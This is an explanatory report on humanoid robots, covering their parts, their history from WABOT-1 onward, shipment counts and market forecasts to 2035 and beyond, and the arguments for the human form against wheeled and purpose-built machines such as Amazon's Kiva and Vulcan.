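# Humanoid robots: the business case for the human form, and its engineering and social costs

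## What humanoid robots are, and who is building them

A humanoid robot is a machine with a torso, two arms and a head in roughly human proportions, usually standing on two legs. Engineers have built them since the 1970s, mostly as research projects and showpieces. Since about 2022, companies in China, the United States and elsewhere have been trying to sell them as workers, on the theory that a robot with a person's reach and stride can take over jobs in buildings laid out for people. Most robots doing commercial work today have other shapes, such as arms bolted to factory floors or low carts that drive themselves around warehouses.

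There is no agreed definition of a humanoid robot. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) counts a robot as fully humanoid only if it walks on two legs and has hands that can reposition an object within their grip. It treats versions with wheels or simple grippers as partial cases. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that counts the world's robots, requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for humans, but does not insist on legs, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). A robot with a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base is usually called a wheeled humanoid, and some sales counts include many of them.

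### One tote, five machines

One common warehouse chore is lifting plastic totes, the open boxes that hold stock, off a cart and setting them on a conveyor a few metres away.

The installer bolts a fixed industrial arm beside the belt, fits a gripper that matches the tote and usually puts a fence around the cell. Somebody still has to push each cart to a marked spot within reach. The arm can then repeat the same lift very fast all day, but it stays where it is if the work moves to the other end of the building.

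A wheeled transport robot can take totes to the conveyor, which the arm can't do. It either drives under the cart and moves the whole cart, or carries one tote on its back and passes it to the belt on powered rollers, provided the rollers and belt are at the same height. It has nothing to lift with, so a person or another machine has to load it.

The mobile manipulator combines the two: one or more arms on a wheeled base, with no attempt to look human. It drives to the cart, picks up a tote, drives to the belt and puts the tote down. Its designers can mount the arm wherever the job requires. A wheeled humanoid does the same job with a torso that bends and two arms that take the tote by its ends, as a person would. The two types differ only slightly, and Liu and colleagues classify the wheeled humanoid as a "mobile manipulator".

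A legged humanoid walks to the cart, squats, grips the tote, straightens up, steps round and sets it on the belt. It needs about as much floor space as a person and could step over a cable. It also has to keep its balance throughout, with the load held out in front. This is called dynamic balance, which means the robot stays upright only by making constant powered corrections and falls if it loses power. Legs add little to this chore on a flat warehouse floor. The argument for them is that the same robot could also climb stairs, work in narrow aisles and might do other jobs.

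### The parts

Mechanically, a humanoid robot is a frame with a few dozen actuators, a battery and a computer. Each actuator is a motor with its gearing and electronics, and it moves one joint.

The simplest hands are paddles or two-fingered grippers, which are enough to handle a tote. A hand that meets Liu and colleagues' full definition can shift an object within its grasp, the way a person turns a key between finger and thumb. That takes many small actuators in the fingers or forearm. Dexterity, or skill in handling objects, depends at least as much on software as on this hardware.

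A humanoid robot tracks its own movement with encoders, which read the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit, similar to the motion chip in a phone, which measures how the body tilts and accelerates. It senses its surroundings with cameras, depth cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, report that touch-sensitive skin does not last long and is hard to integrate, so few robots have it. For the head, Liu and colleagues recommend cameras 1.5 to 1.7 metres off the ground on a neck that can pan and tilt, so the robot can look at something without turning its whole torso. They add that many current programs for handling objects fail when the view differs from the one they were trained on.

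Digit 5, a nearly six-foot humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics plans to release in 2027, is a recent example of a robot that carries its own battery and computer. It can carry up to 50 pounds, according to *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026), and Agility says it recharges in nine minutes. Some of its software runs on an Nvidia chip system whose top version has a 14-core processor and two graphics processors, the kind of hardware that runs AI models. The computer and motors use the same battery, so computing leaves less charge for movement.

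The control software runs in layers that work at different speeds. Frey and colleagues describe a bottom layer that corrects the motors roughly 200 to 1,000 times a second, a middle layer that handles footsteps and balance 50 to 200 times a second, and a top layer that interprets the scene and plans, running below 30 times a second. In the warehouse, the top layer picks out the tote and the route, the middle one keeps the robot upright, and the bottom one turns the result into electric current for the motors. Engineers used to write most of this software by hand, but increasingly they train it instead.

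### From WABOT-1 to the boom

Historians usually count WABOT-1, which Ichiro Kato's group completed at Waseda University in Tokyo in 1973, as the first full-scale humanoid. Early walkers were statically stable, meaning that they kept their centre of mass above the area enclosed by their feet. They could freeze mid-step without toppling, but they could only shuffle slowly. In the 1980s the American engineer Marc Raibert built hopping and running machines that stayed up by constantly correcting their balance, and other researchers followed him in adopting this approach, known as dynamic balance. Honda's P2, shown in 1996, was the first self-contained two-legged robot to walk using an onboard computer. Its successor ASIMO, introduced in 2000, became the most famous humanoid of its day. It climbed stairs and served drinks at demonstrations, but Honda never turned it into a product, and it gave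 its last public show in March 2022.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a Robotics Challenge from 2012 to 2015, prompted by the Fukushima nuclear accident. Robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs. Several walking robots fell over in the finals, and videos of the falls were widely shared. The winner, DRC-HUBO from the South Korean institute KAIST, could walk, but it could also kneel and roll on wheels at its knees.

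The commercial boom began around 2022. Tesla showed a prototype of its Optimus robot that September, and the start-up Figure began work the same year. Money and enthusiasm for AI explain part of the timing. The other reasons are technical, starting with motors.

Ordinary electric motors spin fast but produce little torque (turning force), so builders of legged robots used to add gearboxes with a high ratio. A gearbox with ratio N multiplies the motor's torque by N, but it also multiplies the rotor's inertia, as measured at the joint, by N². At 100 to 1, that inertia is 10,000 times greater, so the leg strongly resists a sudden push and the gears take the shock of each footfall. Frey and colleagues cite forces of up to three times body weight in running four-legged robots. Hydraulic actuators, which Boston Dynamics used in earlier versions of its Atlas humanoid, were strong enough but expensive,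 noisy and prone to leaks.

The fix was a wide, flat motor that produces high torque and so needs only light gearing. Light gearing adds little friction, so the torque at the joint is close to N × k × I, where N is the gear ratio, k is a constant of the motor and I is the current. A controller can set a leg's force through the current, without a separate force sensor. Some groups published their actuator designs openly, which Frey and colleagues credit with helping to set off a boom in new robots, including Unitree's.

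Developers now train robots to walk in simulation. They build a virtual copy of the robot and use reinforcement learning, in which a small neural network controls the copy by trial and error and is rewarded for results such as holding a set speed without falling. The network can practice for thousands of hours without breaking any hardware. Because it can also learn quirks of the simulator, developers measure how the real motors respond, copy that into the simulation, and vary conditions such as friction and weight from one run to the next. A network that handles all these variations will usually work on the real robot too. It gives up some performance, because its gait is a compromise across many slightly different simulated robots. These networks have fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers, compared with billions in language models.

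The last ingredient came from outside robotics, where companies had already trained large models on text and images from the web. Robotics groups began training the same kind of model to produce movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example of these vision-language-action models. It took a camera image and an instruction in plain English, and returned numbers that specified the robot's next motion. With such a model, an operator could in principle ask the robot for the blue tote instead of programming the task.

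The advances that made humanoids plausible are not specific to the human form, and they have also been improving competing robots. The big gain in robust walking came first on four-legged robots, and RT-2 controlled a one-armed robot on wheels. In *Foreword WR 2025 Service Robots*, Kraus, Graf and Bregler (2025) also expect other robots to benefit from the AI now being developed for humanoids.

### The industry in late 2026

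The largest makers are Chinese. AgiBot, of Shanghai, and Unitree, of Hangzhou, lead by a wide margin, followed by Galbot, UBTech and Leju. The main American makers are Agility, Tesla, Figure, Apptronik (whose robot is called Apollo), 1X and Boston Dynamics, which South Korea's Hyundai owns. European makers, such as Germany's Neura Robotics, account for very few recorded shipments.

Estimates of China's lead in humanoid robots differ slightly. Black's Bloomberg column, *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (2026), reports that China accounted for more than 97% of global shipments in the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates the same share of a total of about 19,100 robots, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). A rival firm, IDC, estimates a 95% share of nearly 25,000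 robots, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research's estimate falls in between, as reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's much higher count of more than 40,000 robots for China alone.

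| Count for January to June 2026 | Reported by | Robots shipped | AgiBot | Unitree | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | TechRepublic | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | The Standard | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | 86% for the top five, all Chinese |
| IDC | Koetsier | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | 95% |
| Chinese industry committee | Tao and Zhang | over 40,000 from China | – | – | 97% |

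The first three counts are close enough to each other to be trusted for rough scale. The fourth comes from a body with an interest in reporting a large number, and the other counts don't support it. The figure of about 78% that some headlines give for China is a different quantity, the share of IDC's total that went to Chinese customers.

Figures for 2025 differ more, but the reason is clearer. IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives about 7,000, because it includes only machines taller than 140 centimetres that are intended for commercial or professional work. Many of the best sellers are shorter, including Unitree's G1, at about 130 centimetres. CGTN (2026) reported that only 1,300 of the 5,200 robots IDC credited to AgiBot were full-size. The IFR also counts only robots declared by the suppliers in its sample, so 7,000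 is best read as a minimum for full-size machines. IDC ranked AgiBot first in the market for 2025, but Unitree claims first place with more than 5,500 robots.

Black notes that the Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list, so American buyers may soon see fewer of them.

Two of the makers went public in 2026, which opened their accounts to outsiders. Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August, selling 40.45 million shares at 150.8 yuan each to raise 6.1 billion yuan (about $905 million). The shares opened at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the offer price, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). Unitree's market value peaked that day at 444.9 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026), compared with revenue of 1.7 billion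 yuan in 2025. The company is profitable, and it also sells four-legged robots, of which it has shipped more than 33,000.

Agility reached the Nasdaq on 5 November by merging with a listed shell company, Churchill Capital Corp XI, in a deal that valued it at $2.5 billion. Its filing shows 2025 sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Investors are therefore paying roughly 1,400 times annual revenue for a company whose value depends on robots it has yet to build. The merger and related financing raised $465 million after fees, while the company had expected more than $620 million before fees.

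Humanoids are still few compared with other robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock of industrial robots in service at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. By the IFR's count, that is about 85 new industrial robots for each full-size humanoid sold. Sales of transport and logistics robots, the wheeled machines from the tote example, reached 117,500, or 17 for each humanoid. Nobody publishes a figure for humanoids in service, but even if every one that IDC has counted since the start of 2025 were still running, they would number about 43,000, less than 1% of the industrial stock. Most of them went to laboratories, classrooms, shows and data-collection centres.

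Forecasters expect this to change quickly. Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 shipments in all of 2026, and Bank of America expects 90,000. To reach the bank's figure, manufacturers would have to ship at least 65,000 in the second half, more than double the first-half total in any of the three independent counts. IDC now forecasts more than 750,000 shipments in 2030, which means shipments would have to more than double every year for five years. The IFR, whose members include the makers of conventional robots, expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in 2029. If both forecasts are right, annual sales of humanoids will almost match those of industrial robots by the end of the decade.

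## The case for one robot shaped like a person

IDC forecasts that sales of humanoids will double every year until 2030. For that to happen, a great many companies will have to choose a humanoid over the robot arms and carts they already know. Makers and their backers give five reasons to expect this. Buildings and tools fit the human body, so a robot with that body can work in existing buildings without construction work. One model that does many jobs can sell in large numbers and become cheap. A robot that can change jobs spends less time idle. People's movements can help train it. And many countries are running short of workers.

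These reasons depend on one another. A humanoid gets cheap only if it sells in large numbers, sells in large numbers only if it can do many jobs, and learns those jobs partly from data that working robots collect. Supporters expect each gain to speed up the next, but a weakness in one part can also hold up all the others.

### Buildings made for people

*Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* (Garg, 2026), written for Siemens, which sells factory-planning software, argues that because factories were built for people, humanoids let manufacturers modernise old plants without costly upgrades or major disruption. Avoiding disruption matters most to a plant that runs day and night, because installing a conventional automated line can mean stopping production while contractors move belts and machines. *Humanoid robots 2026* (Roland Berger, 2026) makes the same case. Roland Berger advises companies on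 entering this market, so it has an interest in the market being large.

The case for the human form depends on the building, and is stronger where there are stairs and raised walkways. A refinery or chemical plant has steel stairs, catwalks and control panels at chest height, and its owner is unlikely to replace the stairs with ramps. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that the human form is an advantage in such places in early trials at hazardous sites. But most of the walking robots that already earn money there have four legs, which are more stable than two. Frey and colleagues describe inspection as the main business case for four-legged machines, citing ANYbotics' ANYmal on offshore oil and gas platforms and Boston Dynamics' Spot in mines and nuclear facilities. Stairs are therefore a reason to buy a robot with legs, but the human shape needs a further reason, usually that the robot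 has to use its hands when it arrives.

Nguyen Canh, Tran Viet and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGuard ASF*, show how much of that is still to come. They work for Strike Robotics, a robot company, and programmed a Unitree G1 to patrol an unstaffed factory for fires, overheating pipes and intruders. They justify using a humanoid because it can use stairs, ladders and narrow passages and turn valves by hand. Yet they leave valve handling to future work, and they compare their system only with simpler detection software, not with a robot of another shape. Their success rates of 88% to 92% are also odd, because they report 20 trials per scenario and no whole number of successes out of 20 gives either figure.

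A legged robot takes up little more floor than a person, so a warehouse with narrow aisles can leave its shelves where they are. However, McKinsey notes that when Amazon piloted Agility's Digit, safety concerns meant the robot had to work in partly separated areas, despite its all-round lidar and cameras. A warehouse that has to keep people away from the robot avoids a refit but loses some floor space. Makers are counting on new safety standards and better sensors to make this separation unnecessary.

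Humanoid robots are most valuable in existing factories that can't close for refitting. Roland Berger lists work that stays manual even in highly automated plants: picking loose parts from bins, hanging parts on overhead conveyors, collecting kits of components for assembly, unpacking deliveries, and fitting cables or hoses. These jobs involve either many variants in small numbers or floppy parts that lie differently each time. A robot that could work at the same bench as a person would save the cost of redesigning the line.

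Conventional robots fail at these jobs mainly because they can't handle the parts, not because of the bench, and so far humanoids have the same difficulty. Roland Berger concedes that in many near-term uses the human form will have "limited benefits" over older kinds of automation. Mikell Taylor, head of robotics strategy at General Motors, expects assembly-line work to stay heavily manual for a long time, according to McKinsey (2026). The buyer of a humanoid also still has to map the site, install chargers or battery-swap stations and connect the robot to the factory's software. McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* describes that last step as expensive and inconsistent. The defensible claim is therefore only that a humanoid can save construction work, since most of the other installation costs remain.

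In theory, homes suit a humanoid robot because they have stairs, drawers and door handles. But for robots that help carers, Frey and colleagues say that mobility is a smaller problem there too than gentle handling, safety around people and understanding what a person wants. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, the consultancy's Ani Kelkar expects more capable versions of today's narrow household robots, such as vacuum cleaners, rather than a true general-purpose butler. Kelkar thinks these could lead to general-purpose machines much later.

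### One long production run

A company that spends F on developing a robot and sells n of them has to recover F/n on each one, on top of the cost of building it. The number sold is small for a machine that does a single task but would be very large for a humanoid that could do hundreds. At that volume, suppliers could also buy better tools and cut their prices.

Costs have fallen quickly. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) reports that the cost of making a humanoid fell 40% in a year, when its analysts had expected 15% to 20%. Carmakers' suppliers help lower costs because electric cars use similar motors, batteries and sensors. Unitree's average price has fallen to about $25,000, with a gross margin of roughly 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). McKinsey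 cautions that Unitree's cheapest humanoids, at under $10,000, can carry almost nothing and have few safety features, so they are suited to research and demonstrations.

One objection is that the rival machines are already mass-produced. Factories install more than 500,000 industrial robots a year, and most of those are standard arms. Engineers customize the gripper, the fence and the program for each customer. Mass-producing a humanoid therefore saves money only if the robot removes the need for that custom engineering, and whether it can depends far more on its software than on its shape.

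Humanoid production is still scattered. Roland Berger counts 106 start-ups and 23 established companies developing humanoids, which built about 16,000 in 2025. That is an average of 124 robots per company, though AgiBot and Unitree built most of them. Companies also differ in how they plan to reach high-volume production. Chinese makers share a broad base of suppliers, release models quickly and cut prices. In the US, Tesla and Figure design their own motors, controls and AI, and Tesla reuses technology it developed for its cars. McKinsey calls the American approach slower and more expensive, but sees it as a bet on better performance and stronger safety. Roland Berger expects hardware designs to settle around 2028 or 2029, and finds that suppliers hesitate to build capacity before then.

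A deeper objection is that a robot built for every job carries joints, sensors and strength that most of those jobs don't require. McKinsey's first suggestion for making humanoids affordable is to fit all of these to the first few tasks, such as moving totes, and to stop building for later ones. That is sensible, but a maker who follows the advice far enough ends up with a purpose-built robot. Supporters can point to the smartphone, which also has parts that many owners never use but is still cheaper than separate gadgets. The comparison works if humanoid sales come anywhere near those of phones, which is disputed.

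### Changing jobs, and learning them

Roland Berger gives the example of a robot that loads a machine during one shift and moves to the logistics area for the next, as the work requires. Doing several jobs can justify a much higher price. Suppose a dedicated machine has only two hours of work a day. A robot that costs four times as much is cheaper per hour of use once it works more than eight hours a day, if both last equally long and cost the same to run.

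Short battery life is an obstacle. McKinsey finds that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, but shifts last eight to 12. Agility says its Digit 5 can recharge in nine minutes, which could largely solve the problem, though the robot does not go on sale until 2027. Other makers plan batteries that staff can swap in minutes.

The harder condition is that the robot must be good at several jobs. Roland Berger says the benefit depends on robots switching tasks reliably and without reconfiguration, while McKinsey reports that current successes come from predictable routes and repeated tasks. A humanoid that can only move totes is idle when there are none to move. Forecasts of when this will change vary. Fortune (2026) reports a prediction that within five to ten years general-purpose humanoids will switch tasks on the fly, in ways older industrial machines can't. McKinsey's Christian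 Jansen expects robots to learn new tasks within hours by watching others, but gives 2040 as the date.

Supporters think the human shape will also help robots learn. A developer can film a person or record their movements with sensors, then adjust the recording to the robot's limb lengths and weight. Frey and colleagues agree that the humanoid form makes such data easier to collect on a large scale. The objection is that a recording of a person lacks a matched record of what the robot sensed and what its motors did, which Roland Berger considers essential.

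Robot training data is scarce. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, used to train one of Meta's language models with the about 1 million episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data. An episode is a recording of a whole task, so the units differ, but no plausible conversion would close the gap.

To get training data, makers put robots to work and record everything. Roland Berger advises them to run pilots of ten to 50 robots and to put varied data ahead of productivity when choosing them. Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) puts China ahead, with 10,000 to 15,000 humanoids deployed by 2025 against hundreds in the United States and South Korea. China's lead in useful data is probably smaller than its lead in robots, because a robot that dances at a trade fair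 collects little data that would help it do a job such as fitting cables.

### Too few workers

Roland Berger projects that between 2025 and 2050 the working-age population will fall by 24% in China and 18% in Europe. About 45% of German manufacturers already lack workers for their vacancies, which take four months on average to fill. Many workers also turn down night shifts and harsh conditions when they can find a service job. The Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) argues that these shortages will lead employers to want flexible robots even before the robots match human abilities. The argument is weaker for the United States, where Roland Berger expects the working-age population to grow by 4%, mainly through migration.

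Japan's experience complicates the case for care robots. The country aged early, and by 2018 its national government had spent well over $300 million on developing robots to care for the elderly. Yet a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care institutions found that only about 10% had introduced any care robot, according to *Roland Berger says humanoid robot manufacturing could be $750 billion market*, an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk. In a 2021 study of 444 people who provided care at home, only 2% had any experience with a care robot.

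Those robots came before the recent advances in AI, as supporters can fairly point out, but Japan's experience still suggests that a shortage of workers creates demand for help without making a particular machine helpful. A shortage also raises demand for every kind of automation, including conveyor belts, so it is little evidence of which shape of robot will win.

### What the forecasts assume

Banks and consultancies have turned these arguments into market forecasts, which investors use to justify paying large sums for companies with small sales. Most of the forecasts cover 2035, and their estimates of annual revenue for that year range from $15 billion to $750 billion. The banks also earn fees from trading shares and taking companies public.

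| Forecast for 2035 | Humanoids sold in the year | Revenue | Revenue per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) | over 700,000 | about $15 billion | about $21,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 1.4 million | $38 billion | about $27,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 6.5 million | $138 billion | about $21,000 |
| Bank of America Institute | 10 million | – | – |
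| Roland Berger, baseline | 10 million | $300 billion | $30,000 |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 30 million | $750 billion | $25,000 |

The last column, revenue divided by sales, shows that the forecasters nearly agree on price, but their estimates of how many robots the world will buy differ by a factor of more than 40. So their main disagreement is over how many jobs a humanoid will be able to do.

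In 2024, Goldman Sachs estimated a potential demand for 1.1 million to 3.5 million humanoids by assuming that they would replace 5% to 15% of the labour in car manufacturing and in dangerous work such as disaster rescue and nuclear maintenance. If one robot replaces one worker, that implies a pool of about 22 million jobs. The demand estimate is directly proportional to the replacement rate, for which there was almost no evidence at the time. The bank also offered a "blue-sky" scenario, which *Humanoid Robot*, by Du, Isayama and colleagues, bases on humanoids meeting the shortage of factory labour and the demand for help in homes and elderly care.

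Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for the humanoid robot market twice. Its earlier report, *Humanoid Robots*, forecast a $6 billion market, or $154 billion by 2035 if makers completely overcame every hurdle of design, technology, price and public acceptance. In 2024 the bank raised the $6 billion to $38 billion, mainly because AI had progressed faster than its analysts expected. In August 2026 it raised the forecast to $138 billion, with warehouses as the first big market and car factories next, according to 龙, in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The bank's main forecast is now close to the $154 billion it once expected only if makers overcame every hurdle.

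Roland Berger's forecast assumes that a full-size robot will cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 and about $2 an hour to operate, and that supply will grow as it has in other industries. At $2 an hour, nearly any manual job in a rich country becomes a candidate for automation. The study's breakdown of parts implies 15 million full-size robots and 15 million small ones, which would bring in $600 billion at the top of its price ranges. That is $150 billion short of its optimistic figure, and the difference must come from higher prices or from something other than the robots.

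McKinsey is more cautious than Roland Berger, whose baseline for 2040 is $600 billion for humanoids alone. McKinsey's base case for that year is $370 billion for general-purpose robots of every shape, including those on wheels or four legs. McKinsey lists what has to go right: AI models need rich data from physical work, robots must run twice as long on their own, hands must become much cheaper and tougher, suppliers must agree on standards, and managers must accept a slow return.

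One of the largest forecasts, Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025), puts the market at $5 trillion by 2050, with about 1 billion robots in use. According to Jonas and Zhong's *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (2025), the bank's model multiplies robots sold by their price. Jonas prefers to compare the total with the world's wages, which he puts at $40 trillion, or 4 billion workers at $10,000 each. One billion robots would be one for every four of those workers. A year later, CnTechPost reports, Morgan Stanley raised its market forecast to $7.5 trillion but still expected 1 billion robots, so the increase does not come from more robots.

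Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, and its forecast is higher than Morgan Stanley's mostly because it includes more household robots. It expects 62% of its humanoids to be in homes, while Morgan Stanley expects only 80 million there by 2050. Excluding household robots, Bank of America forecasts about 1.1 billion and Morgan Stanley 930 million. Bank of America also expects 300 million robots in use by 2040, but its yearly sales forecasts add up to only 29 million by the end of 2035. To reach 300 million, makers would have to sell an average of 54 million a year over the next five years, more than five times the 2035 rate, even if no robot wore out.

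Short-term forecasts have so far been too low. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting Chinese shipments of 14,000 humanoids, doubled that in January and raised it to 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). The bank attributes the increases to a faster move from demonstrations to commercial use, while Interact Analysis attributes current demand to small deployments, subsidies and strategic partnerships. Both explanations can be true, but only repeat orders from customers paying full price would support the long-range forecasts.

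### Governments and audiences

Some of the investment has little to do with cost per hour. China has made "embodied AI" (AI with a physical body) a national priority, which McKinsey links to a $138 billion innovation fund. Roland Berger puts all investment in Chinese humanoid start-ups at $4.1 billion, so humanoids can have received only a small part of that fund. The industry ministry's 2024 road map called for a complete domestic humanoid industry by 2025. It set benchmarks for robots' size and safety, encouraged local production of parts and paid for pilots in factories and logistics hubs. Local governments set their own targets and bring suppliers together. Zhong compares the approach to China's earlier support for solar panels and electric cars.

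Those industries brought China large exports but also too many factories. Morgan Stanley expects humanoids to help raise China's share of world manufacturing from 15% to 16.5% by 2030, but after a trip to Shenzhen its analysts warned of excessive competition and, later, overcapacity. China's planners have also warned of a bubble. A glut would make robots cheap for buyers in other countries, if their governments allow the imports.

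Roland Berger expects US rules on foreign information and communications technology to shut Chinese suppliers out of 13 critical components, beyond the restrictions in the Federal Communications Commission's import ban list. It estimates that such rules and export controls impose cost premiums of two to three times on critical parts. These restrictions weaken the argument from mass production because they split one world market into several smaller ones. Morgan Stanley noted in 2025 that nearly every robot developer still needed critical parts from China or elsewhere in Asia, so American makers would also face higher costs.

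South Korea is spending 700 billion won (about $500 million) in 2026 through a national manufacturing alliance and aims to make 1,000 humanoids a year by 2029. Security is also a motive. Jonas calls the technology "existential", and Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues (2026), analysts at the investment bank William Blair, devote a chapter to the idea that national security concerns make humanoids less risky to commercialise. Governments with such concerns may keep makers in business for years before the robots pay for themselves.

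The human shape also attracts attention, which has a value of its own. A Beijing half-marathon with 21 humanoid entrants made news around the world, even though the fastest robot took two hours and 40 minutes, far behind the human winner. McKinsey lists "brand showcases" among the current uses of humanoids. Roland Berger describes parts suppliers that enter the market as visibly as possible to present themselves to investors as diversifying. In a theme park, the robot's appearance is the product, and Disney already uses a two-legged robot character in its parks and live shows.

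## The case for purpose-built machines and wheels

Theme-park visitors pay partly for how a robot looks, but a warehouse manager pays to have boxes moved. Critics of humanoids argue that copying the human worker is rarely the cheapest way to do that. Engineers have usually automated a job by changing it until a simple machine could do it. On this view, building a robot to do the old job in the old way is the hardest way to automate it.

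Some critics of humanoid robots favour purpose-built machines, while others would keep the humanlike arms and torso but put them on wheels. Many of these critics sell the type of machine they recommend.

### Changing the task

A person washing up feels each plate for dried food and scrubs harder where it sticks. A robot that did the same would need sensitive hands. A dishwasher cleans without them by spraying the plates in a closed box with hot water and detergents too harsh for skin, but the owner has to load the racks and buy plates that can stand the heat.

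Parcel sorting changed in much the same way. A clerk reads the address and carries the parcel to the right cage. In an automated sorting centre, a conveyor takes the parcel past a scanner that reads the barcode on its label, and a tray tips it down a chute. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks, describes how soft shipping bags and suction-cup grippers evolved together until suction became the fastest and easiest way to pick up such a bag. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and started building humanoids at MIT in 1992.

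Amazon's warehouse workers used to walk the aisles looking for each item. In 2012 the company bought Kiva, whose robots drive under a shelving unit, lift it and bring it to a worker who stays in one place. A humanoid walking the aisles would have automated a task that Kiva's robots made unnecessary. As 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) points out, Kiva didn't have to solve the problem of picking up individual products, because a person still decided how to grip a book or a bottle of shampoo. Kiva's successor, Hercules, carries about 567 kilograms, 25 times the load of Agility's Digit 5, and is 20 centimetres high.

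This kind of redesign needs a lot of identical work and an owner who can change everything around the machine, as at Amazon. Most of the case for humanoids is about places that may have neither, such as a workshop that makes 40 different products in a rented building.

### What Amazon's robots still can't do

By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, most of which move goods. Only a few thousand were arms that pick up products or parcels, and Amazon expects to more than double the number of these arms during 2026. Its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, uses eight different robotic systems, according to Amazon. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to internal documents seen by the New York Times, Amazon expects automation to save about 30 cents an item and to let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Those are plans, but they show how much a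 company can hope to save with almost no humanoids.

A robot does not need a human shape to take conversational instructions. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile warehouse robot that responds to them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

Redesign has not fully automated picking. Amazon built a robotic arm called Vulcan to reach into crowded shelf compartments, including the top ones, about 2.4 metres up, which workers need a ladder to reach. 虎嗅网 reports that in the first three months of 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to take out an item, or 90.9%. But the system had already passed about 19.4% of requests to a person because it couldn't plan the movement. If Vulcan attempted all the others, it completed roughly 73% of all requests. Each handover can also mean moving the shelf an extra time through a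 busy building.

The shelf already comes to the worker, so a robot doing this work doesn't need legs. Supporters of humanoids could still say the work calls for a humanlike robot, but it only calls for better hands, or better software for existing grippers.

Purpose-built machines also fail, and their owners can't easily give them other work. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated arms that combined three workstations into one and could handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stocks. By the following February the company had stopped using it, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon says it will reuse the underlying technology. Still, a buyer unsure of next year's work has a reason to prefer a more general robot.

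### Unused joints and flat floors

A robot needs six independent movements, or degrees of freedom, to place a rigid object at any position and angle. Four are enough for a tote that stays level. Boston Dynamics' Atlas has 56, according to Live in the Future's *France Built a $105 Million Robot. Korea Put One in a Warehouse* (2026). The buyer pays for all 56, and each can break.

Suppose each joint has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, and any failure stops the robot. A machine with six joints would stop about once every 167 days, and one with 56 about once every 18 days. Real joints fail at different rates, and a robot might keep working with a stiff finger, so the example exaggerates the gap. But a humanoid still needs much more reliable joints than a simple arm to achieve the same uptime.

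The leg joints are the easiest to question, because most sites that now buy robots have flat floors. Vivian Sun, a vice president at the start-up Genesis AI, told Reuters that this is why the company put its first robot on wheels, and that legs would make sense only for uses such as climbing stairs, according to Live in the Future. Leo Ma, chief executive of RoboForce, takes the same view in The Decoder's *'There is a great invention called wheels,' says the RoboForce CEO*. RoboForce sells a four-wheeled robot that can lift more than humanoid models. Ali Raja, a managing director at the long-established robot-arm maker ABB, sees the most value in factories from putting arms on mobile bases, according to Slashdot's *Robot Industry Split Over That Humanoid Look*.

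Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate managers and does not sell robots, forecast in January 2026 that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond experiments in manufacturing and supply chains, and that fewer than 20 would use them in production (Gartner, 2026). It expects most of that smaller group to keep the robots in tightly controlled settings. Its reasons are the robots' limited dexterity and adaptability, the difficulty of connecting them to existing systems, high costs and short battery life.

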